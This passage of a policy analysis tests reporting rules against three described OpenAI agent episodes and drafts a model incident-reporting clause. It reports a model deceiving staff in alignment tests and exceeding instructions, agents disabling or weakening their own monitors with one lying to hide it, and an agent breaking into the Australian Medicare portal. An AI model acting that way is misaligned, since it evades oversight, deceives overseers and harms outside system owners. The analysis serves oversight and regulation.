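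If a regulator applied the rules to in-house copies of a model on sale, OpenAI's write-up of the GPT-6 Astra episode would be due around March 1, 2027, nearly five months after the company discovered the episode. If the rules also covered purely internal models, the Medicare write-up would have been due at the end of November. Both deadlines would be too late to help anyone stop an agent that was still misbehaving.

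NHTSA's proposed list of open evaluations would do better. It would include any safety issue a company was evaluating for a possible defect decision "or other field action". If its two-month periods ran from January, the July–August list would probably have included the Medicare inquiry, since OpenAI was still investigating and might have to warn outsiders. A list filed in the first week of September would have arrived before the email.

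The September–October list would have included the monitors, with the cause given as "unknown". The list suits this case particularly well because OpenAI knew what had happened but not why. GPT-6.1 Astra fits the list less easily, because a company can't take field action on a product that hasn't been deployed. An AI rule could require a list organized by behavior instead, which would include the model if the inquiry had stayed open for more than two weeks.

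The crash order would not require a report on GPT-6.1 Astra or the monitors, because neither episode reached anyone else's system. It would cover the Medicare break-in, but the deadline would depend on which outcomes an AI version of the order listed as serious. If unauthorized access counted as a serious outcome in itself, the report would have been due on August 17. If the deadline depended on damage, as it does for minor crashes, the report would have been due on September 15, five days after OpenAI's email. Either way, OpenAI would have had to report the date, the system affected and what the agent did, and could have explained the cause in a later update.

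SB 53 wouldn't clearly require an incident report in any of the three cases. GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive researchers during alignment tests, and the law probably excludes deception during such tests. The law would have required OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model, but OpenAI canceled the release, so that duty never applied. The Medicare break-in injured no one, fell far short of a catastrophe, and involved no known deception of OpenAI.

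The agent that lied about its monitor comes closest to falling under the clause. It was doing ordinary work, and the control it removed was the developer's own. But the lie came after the removal, so someone has to decide whether lying to cover up the removal counts as subverting a control. The episode would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which is hard to argue while "benign" over-persistence remains a possible explanation. If the episode qualified, OpenAI would have owed California a short, plain statement by October 21. The other agent weakened a monitor without a reported lie, so it would probably fall outside the clause.

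OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a procedure for identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally, so staff presumably considered the question. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't look up the answer.

| Rule | GPT-6.1 Astra | Weakened monitors | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Yes, by October 13 at the latest | Yes, October 21 | Yes, August 27 |
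| Drugs on sale, 15-day report | No | Only if "serious" includes potential harm: October 21 | Only if "serious" includes potential harm: August 27 |
| Early warning data | No | Only if in-house copies count: about March 1, 2027 | Only if internal models count: end of November |
| Proposed list of evaluations | Only if unreleased models count: date unknown | Yes, September–October list | Probably, July–August list |
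| Crash order | No | No | Yes, August 17, or September 15 if damage decides |
| SB 53 incident report | Probably not | Only if the lie subverted a control and showed catastrophic risk: October 21 | No |
| *What OpenAI did* | *Confirmed the cancellation on September 28* | *Published an account on October 20* | *Emailed the agency on September 10* |

### Why the answers differ

Only the drug-trial rule clearly covers GPT-6.1 Astra. It depends on what a finding would lead a company to do, which can be judged before anything has gone wrong. The crash order covers only the Medicare break-in, because it applies only after contact with the outside world.

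The drug-trial rule probably looks better here than it would in a wider sample, because all three episodes happened in testing, training or internal use, the stage the rule was written for. If a customer's agent had broken into the portal, the rules for products on sale would matter more. The crash order also has a firmer starting point for its deadline, since OpenAI would have had notice as soon as someone knew of an alleged break-in.

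Most of the conditional answers depend on whether a rule covers harm or behavior, and the rest depend on whether an unreleased model counts as a product. An AI law could settle both questions in a sentence or two by listing the behaviors to report and covering models from the start of training.

None of the rules would have ensured that the right people in Australia found out quickly. A report to an American regulator on August 17 would not by itself have closed the security hole in Canberra's systems, and other attackers could have found it while OpenAI was investigating. The company also needed to warn the Australian agency directly, through someone better placed to respond than the reader of a tip-off inbox.

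### A model clause

The clause below uses the drug-trial rule's test for which findings must be reported. Its reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice, as in the crash order.

1. **Trigger.** A developer must report any event in which its model enters a computer system without the owner's permission, or disables or weakens monitoring that nobody specifically told it to change, whether or not harm follows. It must also report any finding, from a test or from use, that would ordinarily lead a responsible developer to delay a release, restrict a model or strengthen its safeguards. For tests designed to provoke a behavior, the developer reports the combined result and not each run.
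2. **Day zero.** For an event, the clock starts on the day anyone working for the developer reads the record and recognizes the behavior, or receives an outside allegation of it. For a finding, it starts when staff confirm a result that meets the trigger, or the failure that takes a test past a limit set in advance. Staff must read any record that a monitor flags as serious within two working days.
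3. **First notice.** The developer must notify the regulator, and the security staff of any outside organization affected, within three working days of day zero. The notice can be brief, and it is not an admission of fault.
4. **Update.** The developer must send important new information within 15 days of obtaining it, including the numbers of runs and failures.
5. **Periodic list.** Each month, the developer must list every inquiry into a reportable behavior that has been open for more than two weeks or has closed since the last list, with the reason for closing it.

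The word "specifically" matters because both agents in the October cases treated routine instructions as permission. If the clause excused any "authorized" change, a developer could argue that such instructions authorized what the agent did. As written, the clause would still let an employee tell an agent to remove an obsolete alert without creating a reportable event.

### The clause applied to the three cases

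The GPT-6.1 Astra results would be reportable as a finding. Even if day zero were as late as September 28, the first notice would be due on Thursday, October 1. It might read: "In tests, this model deceived staff and exceeded its instructions more often than GPT-6 Astra. We have canceled the October release. Counts will follow." If the apps the model accessed without permission belonged to outsiders, that would also be a reportable event, but nobody would have to establish who owned them before sending the notice.

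The true day zero would have to come from OpenAI's internal records. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. A dated report would make it much harder to dispute when someone at the company knew of a problem.

Both monitoring episodes would be reportable, whether or not the agent lied and whatever its reasons. The notice about the case discovered on October 6 would be due on October 9, which was 11 days before OpenAI published anything. OpenAI would include the other agents that launched software without monitoring in that notice or an update, depending on when it found them. The inquiry would then stay on the monthly list until the company had an explanation or gave a reason for stopping.

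For the Medicare break-in, the notice to the regulator and to Services Australia would have been due by August 17, which was 24 days before the email. It could have been a shorter version of that email, with the extent of the access marked as unknown. If OpenAI found the intrusions at the other agencies later, it would have had to warn each agency within three working days and update the regulator.

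The clause would have produced a report in June only if a monitor had flagged the run at the time. Whether one did isn't public. If one did, the duty to read serious flags would have brought the notice forward by almost two months.

The same case shows how the clause could discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI discovered the break-in only because it went back through old runs. Suppose staff read 500 suspicious records from a similar search in one week and find 60 reportable events. The company would face 60 separate three-day deadlines, while a rival that never searched would face none. The easiest way to avoid the paperwork would be to search fewer runs, or to let software collect the records and put off reading them.

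To reduce this problem, the regulator could accept one notice for the whole search, with confirmed cases added each week, but keep the three-day deadline for warning outsiders. When an incident at one company reveals a new kind of failure, the regulator could also require every developer to search its own records, so that the company that looks hardest isn't the only one with something to report.
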